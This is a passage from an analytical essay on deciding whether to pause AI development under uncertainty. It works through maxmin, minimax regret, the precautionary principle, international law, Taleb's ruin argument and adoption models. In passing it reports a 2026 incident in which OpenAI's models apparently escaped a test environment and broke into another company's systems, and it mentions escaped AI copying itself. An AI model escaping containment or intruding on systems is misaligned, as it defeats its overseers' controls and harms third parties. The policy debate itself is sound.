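*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) traces this rule to the statistician Abraham Wald. In a 1951 review of Wald's book, Leonard Savage objected that considering only the worst case was too pessimistic, and suggested what became the minimax regret rule. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have in the same situation. A government that paused has a regret of 100 if AI turns out to be safe, and one that continued has a regret of 1,000 if AI turns out to be dangerous. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which again means pausing.

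The two rules agree here partly because of the numbers. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that they lead to the same choice only in special cases. If safe AI were worth 1,100, the largest regret from pausing would be 1,100, and the government should continue under minimax regret. It should still pause under maxmin, even if safe AI were worth a million.

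In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out maxmin expected utility, a rule for bounded uncertainty, where people can defend only a range of probabilities. The government finds each option's lowest expected value across the range and picks the option for which that value is highest. Suppose the chance that AI is dangerous lies between 1% and 20%. Continuing has its lowest expected value at 20%, where it is worth 80 − 200 = −120. Pausing is worth 0 at every probability, so the labs should pause. If the range is 1% to 5%, the lowest expected value of continuing is 95 − 50 = 45, so the labs should continue.

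Only the top of the range matters in this calculation, and the labs should pause whenever it is above 9%. People who dislike this can use minimax regret instead. Take a range of 1% to 15%. If 15% is right, continuing is worth −65, which is 65 worse than pausing. If 1% is right, continuing is worth 89, so pausing gives up 89. Because 65 is the smaller regret, the labs should continue under minimax regret, but they should pause under maxmin expected utility.

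The table is a counterexample to premise A2 of the case against costly precaution, because a government could have a coherent reason to pause without assigning any probabilities. The government would still have to defend its payoffs and decision rule to the people it restricts. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that reasonable people may reject a rule that gives no weight to the benefits of AI, just as they may reject someone's estimate of the risk.

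### The Ellsberg choices

Much of the motivation for using such rules, rather than guessing a probability and calculating as usual, comes from a problem that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. You draw one ball and win $100 if its color matches your bet. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. The same people often prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow.

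No set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers red to black should think that red is more likely. Adding yellow to both bets raises the chance of winning by the same amount, so that person should also prefer red or yellow to black or yellow.

Maxmin expected utility explains why people choose the bet with known odds in both pairs. In the first pair, a bet on red has an expected value of about $33 whatever the mixture, while a bet on black is worth nothing if all 60 unknown balls are yellow. In the second, a bet on black or yellow has an expected value of about $67 whatever the mixture, while a bet on red or yellow is worth only about $33 if none of the balls is yellow.

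Minimax regret does not explain the Ellsberg choices. Someone who bets on red gives up $33 of expected winnings if all 60 unknown balls are black, and someone who bets on black gives up $33 if none are. Because the largest regrets are equal, the rule doesn't favor either bet, and the same is true of the other pair. The choices are therefore evidence that people dislike unknown odds, but not that they follow Savage's minimax regret rule.

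It isn't obvious that these choices are rational. People may suspect that someone has rigged the urn, or may be making a mistake. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg that if you toss a coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow, you have exactly a 1 in 3 chance of winning whatever the mixture, the same as for red. So it is hard to see why anyone should pay extra to bet on red. Sunstein adds that people's intuitions here may be poor evidence of what rationality requires, and that more formal work has not settled whether maxmin is rational either.

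Ellsberg's urn is also a loose comparison for an AI pause. One bet in each pair has known odds, and a pause is like that bet only if people know what it would lead to.

### When the worst case should decide

The best-known defense of maxmin comes from John Rawls, who used it in his theory of justice. He thought it suitable only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gaining more than maxmin guarantees, and has other options with outcomes that nobody could easily accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a version of the precautionary principle in 2006. In his example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you should take B, because an extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot.

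AI easily meets the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes, at least for people who take extinction seriously. The condition that nobody cares much about the gains is harder to meet. Sunstein warns against rules that would exclude "miracles", and AI that cured most cancers would be one.

The letter does better on this point than a permanent ban would, because it asked for a pause of only six months. Suppose the loss from delay is 5 instead of 100. If the pause always prevented the catastrophe, it would break even at a 0.5% chance that AI is dangerous. But six months of writing safety protocols might well not be enough to make AI safe. If the pause prevented only one catastrophe in ten, it would break even at about 4.8%.

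In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls maxmin generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he also describes conditions under which it is attractive. His later essay says regulators should decide whether to use it by asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. He thinks they can often answer both questions roughly even when they can't give probabilities. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Under maxmin a government would have to ban it, which is absurd if the country can easily absorb a $10 million loss.

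Sunstein defends the rule against a common objection. Economists such as Richard Musgrave argued against Rawls that only someone with infinite risk aversion would use maxmin, since most people accept a small chance of disaster in return for large gains. Sunstein replies that this assumes people know the chance is small, and under pure Knightian uncertainty they don't. He concedes that the objection holds when people can justify a range of probabilities. If everyone agrees that the chance of something terrible is between 0.02% and 0.05%, a government that insisted on eliminating it at any price would be overreacting.

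Sunstein also imagines a society that faces up to 1,000 possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities, along with many lesser dangers that are quite likely. It can eliminate any of them, but only at great expense. If it follows maxmin, it may spend everything on one possible catastrophe and have nothing left to prevent a very bad outcome that has a 90% chance. This is a good objection to using the rule for every danger at once, and supporters of a pause have to explain why AI should come before engineered pandemics or nuclear war.

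The rule's past applications are not encouraging. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for it, and the philosopher Jon Elster thought the same of nuclear power. Sunstein remarks that both examples now look badly out of date. In each case, the people applying the rule underestimated what society would lose without the technology. Sunstein still thinks strong precautions can be reasonable for AI.

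Most of Sunstein's more recent writing on AI concerns other questions. In *Brave New World?* (2025), he considers whether AI could help consumers make better choices. Scaling Laws' *Cass Sunstein on What AI Can and Cannot Do* (2025) is an interview about his book *Imperfect Oracle*, in which he argues that AI can remove much of the bias from human decisions but can't predict revolutions or cultural hits. If he is right, better AI may not enable us to estimate the probability of catastrophe, because that too depends on how societies react to something new.

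### When pausing could also end in catastrophe

In the table, pausing is perfectly safe. Sunstein has long criticized precautionary thinking for this kind of assumption. He argues in *Paralyzing Principle* that there are risks on all sides, so a government that tried to take precautions against everything could neither act nor refrain from acting. His 2024 essay lists the creation of new, uncertain risks as one of the serious problems with eliminating a worst case.

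Cowen's claim that nobody can stand still amounts to a similar objection. A pause might let a reckless rival build powerful AI first, or leave people without the AI that would have stopped a pandemic. To account for these risks, the analysis must include a situation in which pausing leads to a catastrophe that continuing would have prevented.

| Option | AI is safe | AI is dangerous | Pausing backfires | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
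|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | −1,000 | 100 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,100 |

Maxmin now gives a tie, because the government could lose 1,000 under either option. If it paused and pausing backfired, it would lose 1,000 and also miss out on a gain of 100, so its largest regret from pausing is 1,100. Its largest regret from continuing is still 1,000, so it should continue under minimax regret.

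This result doesn't depend on how bad a catastrophe is. If the loss were a million instead of 1,000, the largest regrets would be 1,000,000 and 1,000,100. When both options could lead to an equal catastrophe, the ordinary benefits of AI determine which has the smaller largest regret, even though they seemed trivial next to extinction.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) mentions leximin, which refines maxmin by comparing the second-worst outcomes when the worst are equal. Leximin would break the tie here in favor of continuing, whose second-worst outcome is 100, compared with 0 for pausing. A stranger possibility is for a government to toss a fair coin. Its expected loss is then 500 if AI is dangerous and 450 if pausing backfires, so its lowest expected value is −500, compared with −1,000 for either option chosen outright. Few people would want a government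 to settle AI policy this way, which is some evidence against relying on maxmin here.

The usual argument that a pause could backfire is about China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can each race toward superintelligence or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. If both governments think losing control of AI would be bad enough compared with losing the race, each has reason to pause whatever the other does. If they fear it less and are nearly level, both race. In some cases the leader pauses but the country behind does not, because it sees a chance to overtake. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral about a moratorium, but they do take the danger of pausing alone seriously.

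Their model also shows a weakness in the story about China. An AI that escapes control harms both the country that built it and its rival. Pausing backfires in the way the table requires only if a Chinese system would be catastrophic and an American one, built in a hurry to stay ahead, would be safe. If both would be catastrophic, the loss is 1,000 whether American labs continue or pause. If a column for that situation replaces the one in which pausing backfires, maxmin still gives a tie, but neither option causes regret in the new column, so the government should pause under minimax regret.

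The letter also called for a verifiable pause by all key developers, not a unilateral one. A pause that included Chinese labs would give no rival a chance to overtake. The critics' best reply is that nobody could have arranged this in 2023, so a government that followed the letter would have restricted only its own labs.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies took a similar view in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI down, but do not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum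 grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that the signatories say competition prevents any one lab from slowing down alone.

Labs have nevertheless managed short delays. Axios also reports that OpenAI paused its own training after the incident. In September the four biggest labs endorsed slower development (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). By the end of November Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz 2026). Earlier that month, however, ABC News reported that one group had found Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). These events suggest that a lab can stop for some weeks without disaster,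 but they are weak evidence about a six-month pause and even weaker evidence about an indefinite one.

### Which situations belong in the table

Adding one column to the table changed the government's decision, and adding another could change it again. Suppose the new column is a situation in which continuing leads to catastrophe, while a pause gives researchers time to find a better design worth 150. The largest regret from continuing then rises to 1,150, which is more than the 1,100 from pausing, so the government should pause after all.

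Under minimax regret, even an option that nobody would choose can have this effect. The table with three situations could also include a plan to seize every data center in the world. The plan would be worth 150 if AI is dangerous, because the new owners would find a safe design, and −1,100 otherwise, because it would start a war. Its largest regret is 1,200, so the government rejects it. But adding the plan raises the largest regret of continuing to 1,150, because a government that continued could miss out on the 150, and pausing now ranks above continuing. Many decision theorists consider this a serious flaw, since the existence of a terrible plan seems irrelevant to whether pausing is better than continuing.

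Dominitz and Manski note that the chosen action "can vary markedly" with the list of situations a decision maker considers. A decision maker who lists too few claims to know things that nobody knows, and one who lists too many throws away credible information. Dominitz and Manski offer no general test for which situations are realistic. The problem is worse for AI than for most subjects because, as Carpenter and colleagues argue, nobody can list everything that might go wrong.

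Gardiner would count only realistic threats. This is sensible, because without such a limit anyone could reverse a decision by inventing a catastrophe. But Sunstein points out that dismissing an outcome as unrealistic is already a judgment about its probability. Rules meant to work without probabilities therefore need rough ones to determine which threats count. After that, the rules give those probabilities no weight, so a backfire with a one-in-a-billion chance counts as much as one with a 10% chance if both are judged realistic.

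It is better to keep the rough probabilities and use ranges. Suppose the chance that AI is dangerous is at most 20% and the chance that pausing backfires is at most 1%. The lowest expected value is −120 for continuing, as before, and −10 for pausing, so the labs should pause under maxmin expected utility. If the maximum chance of a backfire is instead 15%, the lowest expected value of pausing falls to −150 and the labs should continue. The two options tie when that maximum is 12%.

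The argument that ignorance and irreversibility are enough to justify a costly precaution is weaker if the pause itself might lead to extinction, because being able to lift the pause later wouldn't help. Its supporters need to add the premise that a pause is much less likely to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one, and they need evidence for it, such as a workable way to verify that Chinese labs have stopped too.

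This helps Cowen's side less than it might seem. Under minimax regret, the government should continue only if a pause could lead to a catastrophe about as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. If the loss from a backfire were 800 instead of 1,000, the largest regret from pausing would be 900 and the government should pause. To show that a backfire would be that bad, Cowen would again have to make the kind of prediction he distrusts. Ignorance about AI doesn't settle whether the backfire belongs in the table, so both sides have to argue about what a pause would do, including whether people would learn anything useful during it.

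## The argument that a threat of extinction obliges states to act

Before a government can use a rule such as maxmin, someone has to decide which dangers are realistic enough to count. Lawyers faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when governments began drafting agreements about environmental harms that scientists had not yet confirmed. They developed the precautionary principle, a family of principles under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to act against serious harm. Some lawyers and computer scientists now apply it to AI.

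### A weak principle and a strong one

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as ..." cost-effective measures to protect the environment. A government can still justify leaving a suspect chemical on the market by arguing that a ban would cost too much or wouldn't work, but not by saying that it is waiting for conclusive proof.

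The strong version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity. The UN General Assembly came close to it in the World Charter for Nature (1982): "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed." The Charter is not a treaty, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) mentions a treaty that applies the strong version to one activity. Under a 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic, countries that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea had to report studies showing that it would not harm people or marine life.

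Applied to AI, the weak version means that a government can't refuse to investigate the risk of extinction just because the science is unsettled. Under the strong version, nobody could train a more powerful model until they had shown it was safe. The standard in the 2023 pause letter, that systems be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", is of the strong kind.

### A duty under international law

Druzin and his co-authors, law professors in Hong Kong, argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI as an extinction threat. They sort risks into three categories: those that scientists agree exist, those that scientists accept as possible but can't assign a likelihood to, and those whose existence scientists dispute. They place extinction by AI in the disputed category and argue that the precautionary principle covers it.

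Their main reason is that conclusive evidence might come too late. Vanuatu's ambassador made the same argument for small island states in the 1991 climate negotiations, when the evidence that people were warming the planet was weaker than it is now: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Some courts have also set a low threshold of evidence. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states sponsoring seabed mining must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

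Druzin and colleagues also argue from the right to life, partly because human rights bodies can hear complaints, while it may be hard to find a court with jurisdiction over a case about precaution alone. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody dies. Human rights treaties bind states, not companies, but a state must stop companies on its territory from endangering lives, including lives abroad.

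Druzin and colleagues derive a state's duties on AI from the European Court of Human Rights, which requires states to license and supervise dangerous activities. A state would have to keep assessing the danger of AI, set up a legal framework for licensing, security and supervision, and cooperate with other states. If an AI system killed people, the state would have to investigate and prosecute those responsible. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation open, but they say governments should not authorize AI products until people fully understand their possible harms, including any existential threat. This is a strong version of precaution, and they concede that reversing the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support.

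The weak version is not firmly established in general international law either. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as part of that law, and in 2011 the seabed chamber saw only a "trend" toward such recognition. Some lawyers think the principle applies only to the environment.

The human rights cases also fit AI only loosely. Several concern hazards close to people's homes, such as a waste site or a reservoir, that can kill in well-understood ways. In a case that Torres Strait Islanders brought against Australia, the Human Rights Committee considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead but found no violation of the right to life. Enforcement would also be hardest against the United States and China, where it matters most. The United States has ratified the main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political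 Rights, but doesn't let individuals complain to the Committee, and China has not ratified it. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life is also customary law, which binds every state. They make a plausible case that states must investigate and supervise AI, but a much weaker one that the law already requires anything as expensive as a pause.

### From disagreement to duty

Disagreement among experts is not by itself a plausible indication of danger. Experts can disagree because they start with different assumptions, as the two camps in the forecasting studies did, and a few scientists will dispute almost anything. Druzin and colleagues rely heavily on how many prominent researchers are worried. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers who answered thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

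Events that outsiders can examine are better evidence. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment, which plausibly indicates that developers can't always contain what they build. The escape doesn't come close to showing that AI could kill everyone, but a court could weigh it as evidence.

*Big bang, low bar* (2023) uses its title as a slogan for the idea that the bigger the potential damage, the less evidence should be needed to take a risk seriously. This is a good rule for deciding what to investigate, since investigating takes few resources, but a bad one for deciding what to ban, because anyone could get over the bar by imagining something worse. A similar problem comes up in the debate about protecting AI systems that might be able to suffer. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) points out that a principle that applies only above some threshold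 of probability is hard to use when nobody can tell whether a case is above it.

Disagreement among experts is a better argument that states may act than that they must. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. If qualified experts are split, a government that restricts AI and one that doesn't may both be acting reasonably. A duty to restrict AI would put the second government in breach of the law, and justifying that duty requires some further reason to think the worried experts are right. Experts also disagree about whether particular restrictions would help, so even a government that accepts a duty to do something can't tell from that duty alone what to do.

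### Proportionate to what?

The Rio Declaration requires precautionary measures to be cost-effective, which is a weaker test than requiring their benefits to exceed their costs. Suppose two licensing schemes would each halve a danger, one for $1 billion and the other for $5 billion. The cheaper one is cost-effective, but halving the danger may not be worth $1 billion. Druzin and colleagues think that when the harm could be catastrophic, measures need to pass only the weaker test. For support, they cite Sunstein, who criticizes precautionary thinking but accepts an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potential catastrophes whose probability cannot be estimated.

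Yet the European Union and many national courts also expect a measure to be proportionate, and a government can hardly judge that without some idea of how big the danger is. A rough idea is enough for a cheap measure, but the missing probability becomes a problem again when the measure is expensive.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to put into practice a statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025. The statement called for a ban on superintelligence until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported going ahead. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to be fatal.

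Scher and colleagues propose a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times that many. Smaller runs, down to 10²² operations, would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (high-end AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban some research on better algorithms, and the halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues admit that the world would give up useful AI, that the United States would lose its lead, and that the treaty would create some new risks of authoritarian rule.

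They justify the treaty by saying that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and that societies already take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. If 10% is about right, the treaty might well be proportionate. But the justification then depends on that estimate, because ignorance of the odds would not have been enough. Everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about such estimates therefore applies to this one.

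### Ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues try to justify the strong version without knowing the probability. Nassim Taleb is a former trader who writes about rare, extreme events. The paper is about crops and nuclear power, but people often apply its argument about "ruin" to AI. Ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery, as when a gambler loses everything and has nothing left to bet.

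Someone who takes a small risk of ruin and survives will probably find the next small risk just as reasonable, and the risks accumulate. If each exposure carries a chance *p* of ruin, independently of the others, the chance of ruin within *n* exposures is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A 1% annual risk of ruin compounds to about 63% over 100 years (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and about 95% over 300 years. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

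That claim is too strong for a government planning for the next century. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to only about 1% over a hundred years, and takes almost 7,000 years to reach 50%. The risk also has to persist. If it started at 1% a year and halved every year, the cumulative risk would never reach 2%.

So it matters whether AI is one gamble or many. If every new generation of models brings a fresh 1% chance of catastrophe, the danger grows as in the formula. If the main danger lies in the first system more capable than its makers, and people who survive it know how to control later systems, there is only one gamble and the risk doesn't accumulate. A pause changes the odds of the next gamble only if people learn something in the meantime, and other risks accumulate while they wait. A 0.1% yearly chance of ruin from nuclear war and pandemics comes to nearly 10% over a century, so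 if AI would reduce those dangers, as Cowen expects, the same argument gives some support to building it.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that skepticism about scientists' models should make people more careful. Suppose the effects of a technology follow a bell curve and ruin lies three standard deviations below the average, so that its chance is about 0.13%. If doubts about the model lead us to double the standard deviation but keep the same average, ruin is only one and a half standard deviations away and its chance is 6.7%, about fifty times higher. This is a good answer to anyone who finds uncertainty reassuring. But the calculation assumes that we know the average and that ruin is in the tail, and someone who really has no idea about AI knows neither.

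They would apply the strong version only where harm could be irreversible and spread through the whole system. They also look for "fat tails", where a single extreme event can outweigh all the ordinary ones combined. A reactor accident can devastate a region but not the world, so they leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, because these breed with wild plants and nobody can get them back.

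A program that reads X-rays in one hospital does not meet these conditions, but the most advanced general models come much closer. Copies of one model run all over the world, so a flaw in it is everywhere at once, and a system that escaped could copy itself from one computer to another. Extinction is also irreversible. However, Taleb and colleagues trust technologies that improve in small steps, with mistakes that stay local and that people can learn from, such as Wikipedia and phone apps. AI has mostly developed that way so far. Optimists expect this to continue, while pessimists expect a mistake that doesn't stay local. The conditions help identify which kinds of AI to worry about, but they don't settle the experts' disagreement over whether the risk of ruin is genuine.

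Experience won't soon settle whether genetically modified crops could cause a global disaster. Farmers have grown them since the mid-1990s without one, but Taleb and colleagues would reply that surviving a round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the gun is unloaded. They are right that a short record is weak evidence of safety. With a 1% yearly risk of disaster, the chance of getting through 30 years unharmed is 74%. But if decades of safe use can hardly remove a technology from the list of possible global threats, adding one should require very good reasons.

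The paper also gives less support to AI treaties than its admirers may expect. It recommends removing the dangerous activity rather than adding new interventions, which are likely to create dangers of their own. A company that stops training a model is following this advice, but Scher and colleagues would add inspectors, worldwide chip tracking and, if necessary, the disruption of other countries' AI projects.

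### Bengio's argument from disagreement

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, treats disagreement about AI risk as a reason for caution. His 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* answers 22 questions from an imaginary skeptic. Bengio writes that he would really like someone to convince him there is nothing to worry about, but that he ended up more worried "precisely because of our disagreements", since a sensible plan has to cover all the futures that informed people consider possible. A few months earlier, Cowen had cited "radical agnosticism" in recommending going ahead with AI. Bengio instead recommends "agnostic prudence". He also distinguishes "unlikely" from "uncertain", arguing that if a scenario is broadly plausible and only its details are unclear, people should work on the details rather than dismiss it.

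He doesn't avoid numbers altogether. He asks readers to estimate four probabilities, assuming that regulation doesn't change:

- *A*: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- *B*: if so, someone will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
- *C*: if so, someone will give such a system instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
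- *D*: existing defenses will protect us if *B* or *C* happens.

The risk is then roughly *A* × [1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)] × (1 − *D*). Two people who put *A*, *B* and *C* at 50% but disagree about whether our defenses (*D*) are 90% or 99% reliable will get risks of about 4% and 0.4%. Because the estimates assume no new regulation, they avoid the problem Hickman noticed, where a forecast is low only because the forecaster expects governments to act.

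Bengio adds that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the risk by almost as much. That is true only if misuse is unlikely even without the restriction. If each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing the system, misuse is practically certain with a million users and still about 10% likely with a thousand, so the restriction reduces the risk only tenfold.

A year later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio wrote that rational decision-making under this much uncertainty "leads to the precautionary principle". He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that expert surveys are not enough on their own to drive policy, though he thinks they are an important signal. He prefers to argue, without relying on numerical estimates, that superintelligence is plausible, that it could acquire dangerous goals, most simply by being given them by a person, and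 that nobody knows how to control it. He therefore wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes there is nothing to worry about.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that when the severity is extreme and the likelihood unknown, the precautionary principle "must be applied", as it has been to research that makes viruses more dangerous. In the same paragraph they call the likelihood "non-negligible" and cite surveys in which many researchers put it above 10%. They are right not to rely on ignorance alone, since the likelihood of an alien invasion is also unknown. AI is different because there are reasons to think it could go wrong, and the case for precaution is only as good as those reasons.

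Disagreement does show that nobody is entitled to treat the risk as zero. According to GZERO Media's *AI's existential risks*, Bengio thinks people exaggerate his dispute with Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him. He says they both accept that an existential threat is possible but differ over when it might arrive and whether industry can contain it. The case for state action depends mostly on whether industry can contain the threat, so two people can agree that the threat is possible and still disagree about whether states should act.

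Bengio's own proposals cost less than a ban. In a talk reported by Lowey (2024) in *AI development is like speeding in a car*, he compares AI development to driving on a mountain road in fog. A driver in fog slows down but doesn't give up the journey. Bengio would limit access to superhuman systems that nobody has shown to be safe, and put the most powerful ones in the hands of international organizations. He and his co-authors also want developers to build a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict but have no goals. It could speed up medical research and block dangerous actions by other AI systems. In January 2026 he said that his new research had changed his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026). If the design works, much of the cost of precaution disappears. If it doesn't, his position falls back on what he told Fortune (2025), that even a 1% chance of a catastrophe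 such as extinction is "not acceptable", which sounds like the strong principle.

### Lost benefits and the missing stopping point

Writers on innovation policy object that the precautionary principle takes account of the harms of a new technology but not the harms of going without it. Druzin and colleagues quote the law professor John McGinnis, who says that regulators should wait until they know more, because AI's benefits are certain and there is no consensus that it threatens our existence. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warned in 2019 that precautionary rules based on exaggerated fears would slow the adoption of AI and hurt economic growth.

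Golden rice, which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A to poor people who don't get enough, illustrates the concern. Taleb and colleagues object that there are other ways to provide the vitamin, and they compare selling modified crops as a cure for famine to urging the poor to play Russian roulette. The objection is reasonable if the alternatives reach people. The comparison assumes that modified crops carry a real risk of catastrophe.

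Bengio thinks caution is worthwhile even if it means finding a cure for cancer "a bit later". Whether it is depends on the size of the risk and how much of it the delay would remove. Cancer kills roughly 10 million people a year. If advanced AI would halve that, a year's delay would mean 5 million more deaths. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so the delay is worthwhile if it removes more than a sixteenth of the risk. If the chance is 0.01%, the expected deaths are 800,000, and counting only people now alive, no reduction in the risk could justify the delay. Bengio's reply is therefore convincing to someone who already thinks the risk is around 1%.

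Critics also say that the principle has no limit, since people can suspect almost any technology of causing some harm. Taleb and colleagues reply that people can go on crossing roads and inventing things as long as their mistakes stay local. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic, for example, doesn't endanger the rest of humanity. Bengio likewise exempts specialized AI, and would speed up its development where it does good.

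It is harder to say when a restriction should end. If governments restrict AI because experts disagree, they may have to keep restricting it for as long as the disagreement lasts. That could be a long time, since skeptics and worriers who spent eight weeks talking to each other barely changed their views. A ban that lasts until scientists reach a broad consensus gives a stubborn minority of them something like a veto.

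Trade law has a more practical rule. Under a WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a country that lacks sufficient evidence may adopt a provisional measure, but must look for the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time. A similar rule for AI would answer much of the objection. It would also oblige governments to say what they expect to learn while the restriction is in force, and how.

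## Acemoglu and Lensman against Gans: does waiting or using AI teach us more?

Under the WTO's rule on provisional measures, a government that acts on insufficient evidence must seek more. Where it should look depends on how people discover a technology's harms. They may learn by waiting, through time and study, however few people use the technology, or they may learn by doing, as they use it more widely. A government that slows AI adoption gives up some benefits, but it makes a better decision later if waiting reveals the harms. If only use reveals them, the government may learn nothing from a pause.

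Two economic models lead to nearly opposite conclusions because of this difference. Daron Acemoglu, who signed the 2023 pause letter, and Todd Lensman, both of MIT, assume learning by waiting and recommend slow adoption. Joshua Gans, of the University of Toronto, assumes learning by doing and often recommends faster adoption.

### Waiting to see whether a disaster comes

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors. Each can use an old technology or a new one, such as AI, which improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Every sector using the technology after a disaster does damage in proportion to how capable it has become. Most sectors would then want to switch back, but some can't. For example, schools may be unable to get rid of language models even once it is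 clear that students are learning less.

Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Suppose the prior probability that one is coming is 20%, and that such a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. If one is coming, there is then a 37% chance that it won't arrive in the first 20 years. After 20 years without a disaster, the posterior probability that one is coming is therefore 0.2 × 0.37 / (0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8), or about 8%. The probability falls at the same speed whether every sector uses AI or none does.

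A sector should adopt the new technology once

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ / (ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ / (ρ − gₙ)].

The symbols mean the following:

- Qₒ and Qₙ are the quality of the old and new technologies, and gₒ and gₙ are the rates at which they improve.
- α is how well the new technology suits the sector, so the sector produces Qₒ with the old technology and αQₙ with the new one.
- δ is the damage the sector would do each year after a disaster, as a multiple of Qₙ.
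- μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is.
- η is the chance that the sector can't switch back.
- ρ is the yearly discount rate, which makes future gains and losses count for less than present ones.

The left side is what the sector gains by using AI this year. The right side is the chance that a disaster happens this year and the sector cannot switch back, multiplied by what society would then lose. That loss is the output the sector would have had from the old technology, plus the harm AI does beyond the value of what it produces. By waiting a year, society gives up the gain on the left but keeps the option of never adopting AI, which is worth the amount on the right.

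Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a discount rate of 4%, an old technology that improves by 2% a year and a new one that improves by 2.6%. The two start equally good. Half the sectors that adopt AI can't switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. For a sector in the middle, with damage of three times its output, the chance of a disaster falls to about 5% after 30 years without one. AI would then raise the sector's output by about 20%, but the expected loss is about 29% of its output, so it should wait. The gain exceeds the expected loss from about year 35.

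On these assumptions the whole economy should take about 40 years to adopt AI fully, or almost 60 if AI improves by 3.8% a year instead. The condition gives these shares of sectors that should be using AI if no disaster has happened:

| Year | Chance that a disaster is coming | AI improves 2.6% a year | AI improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
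| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

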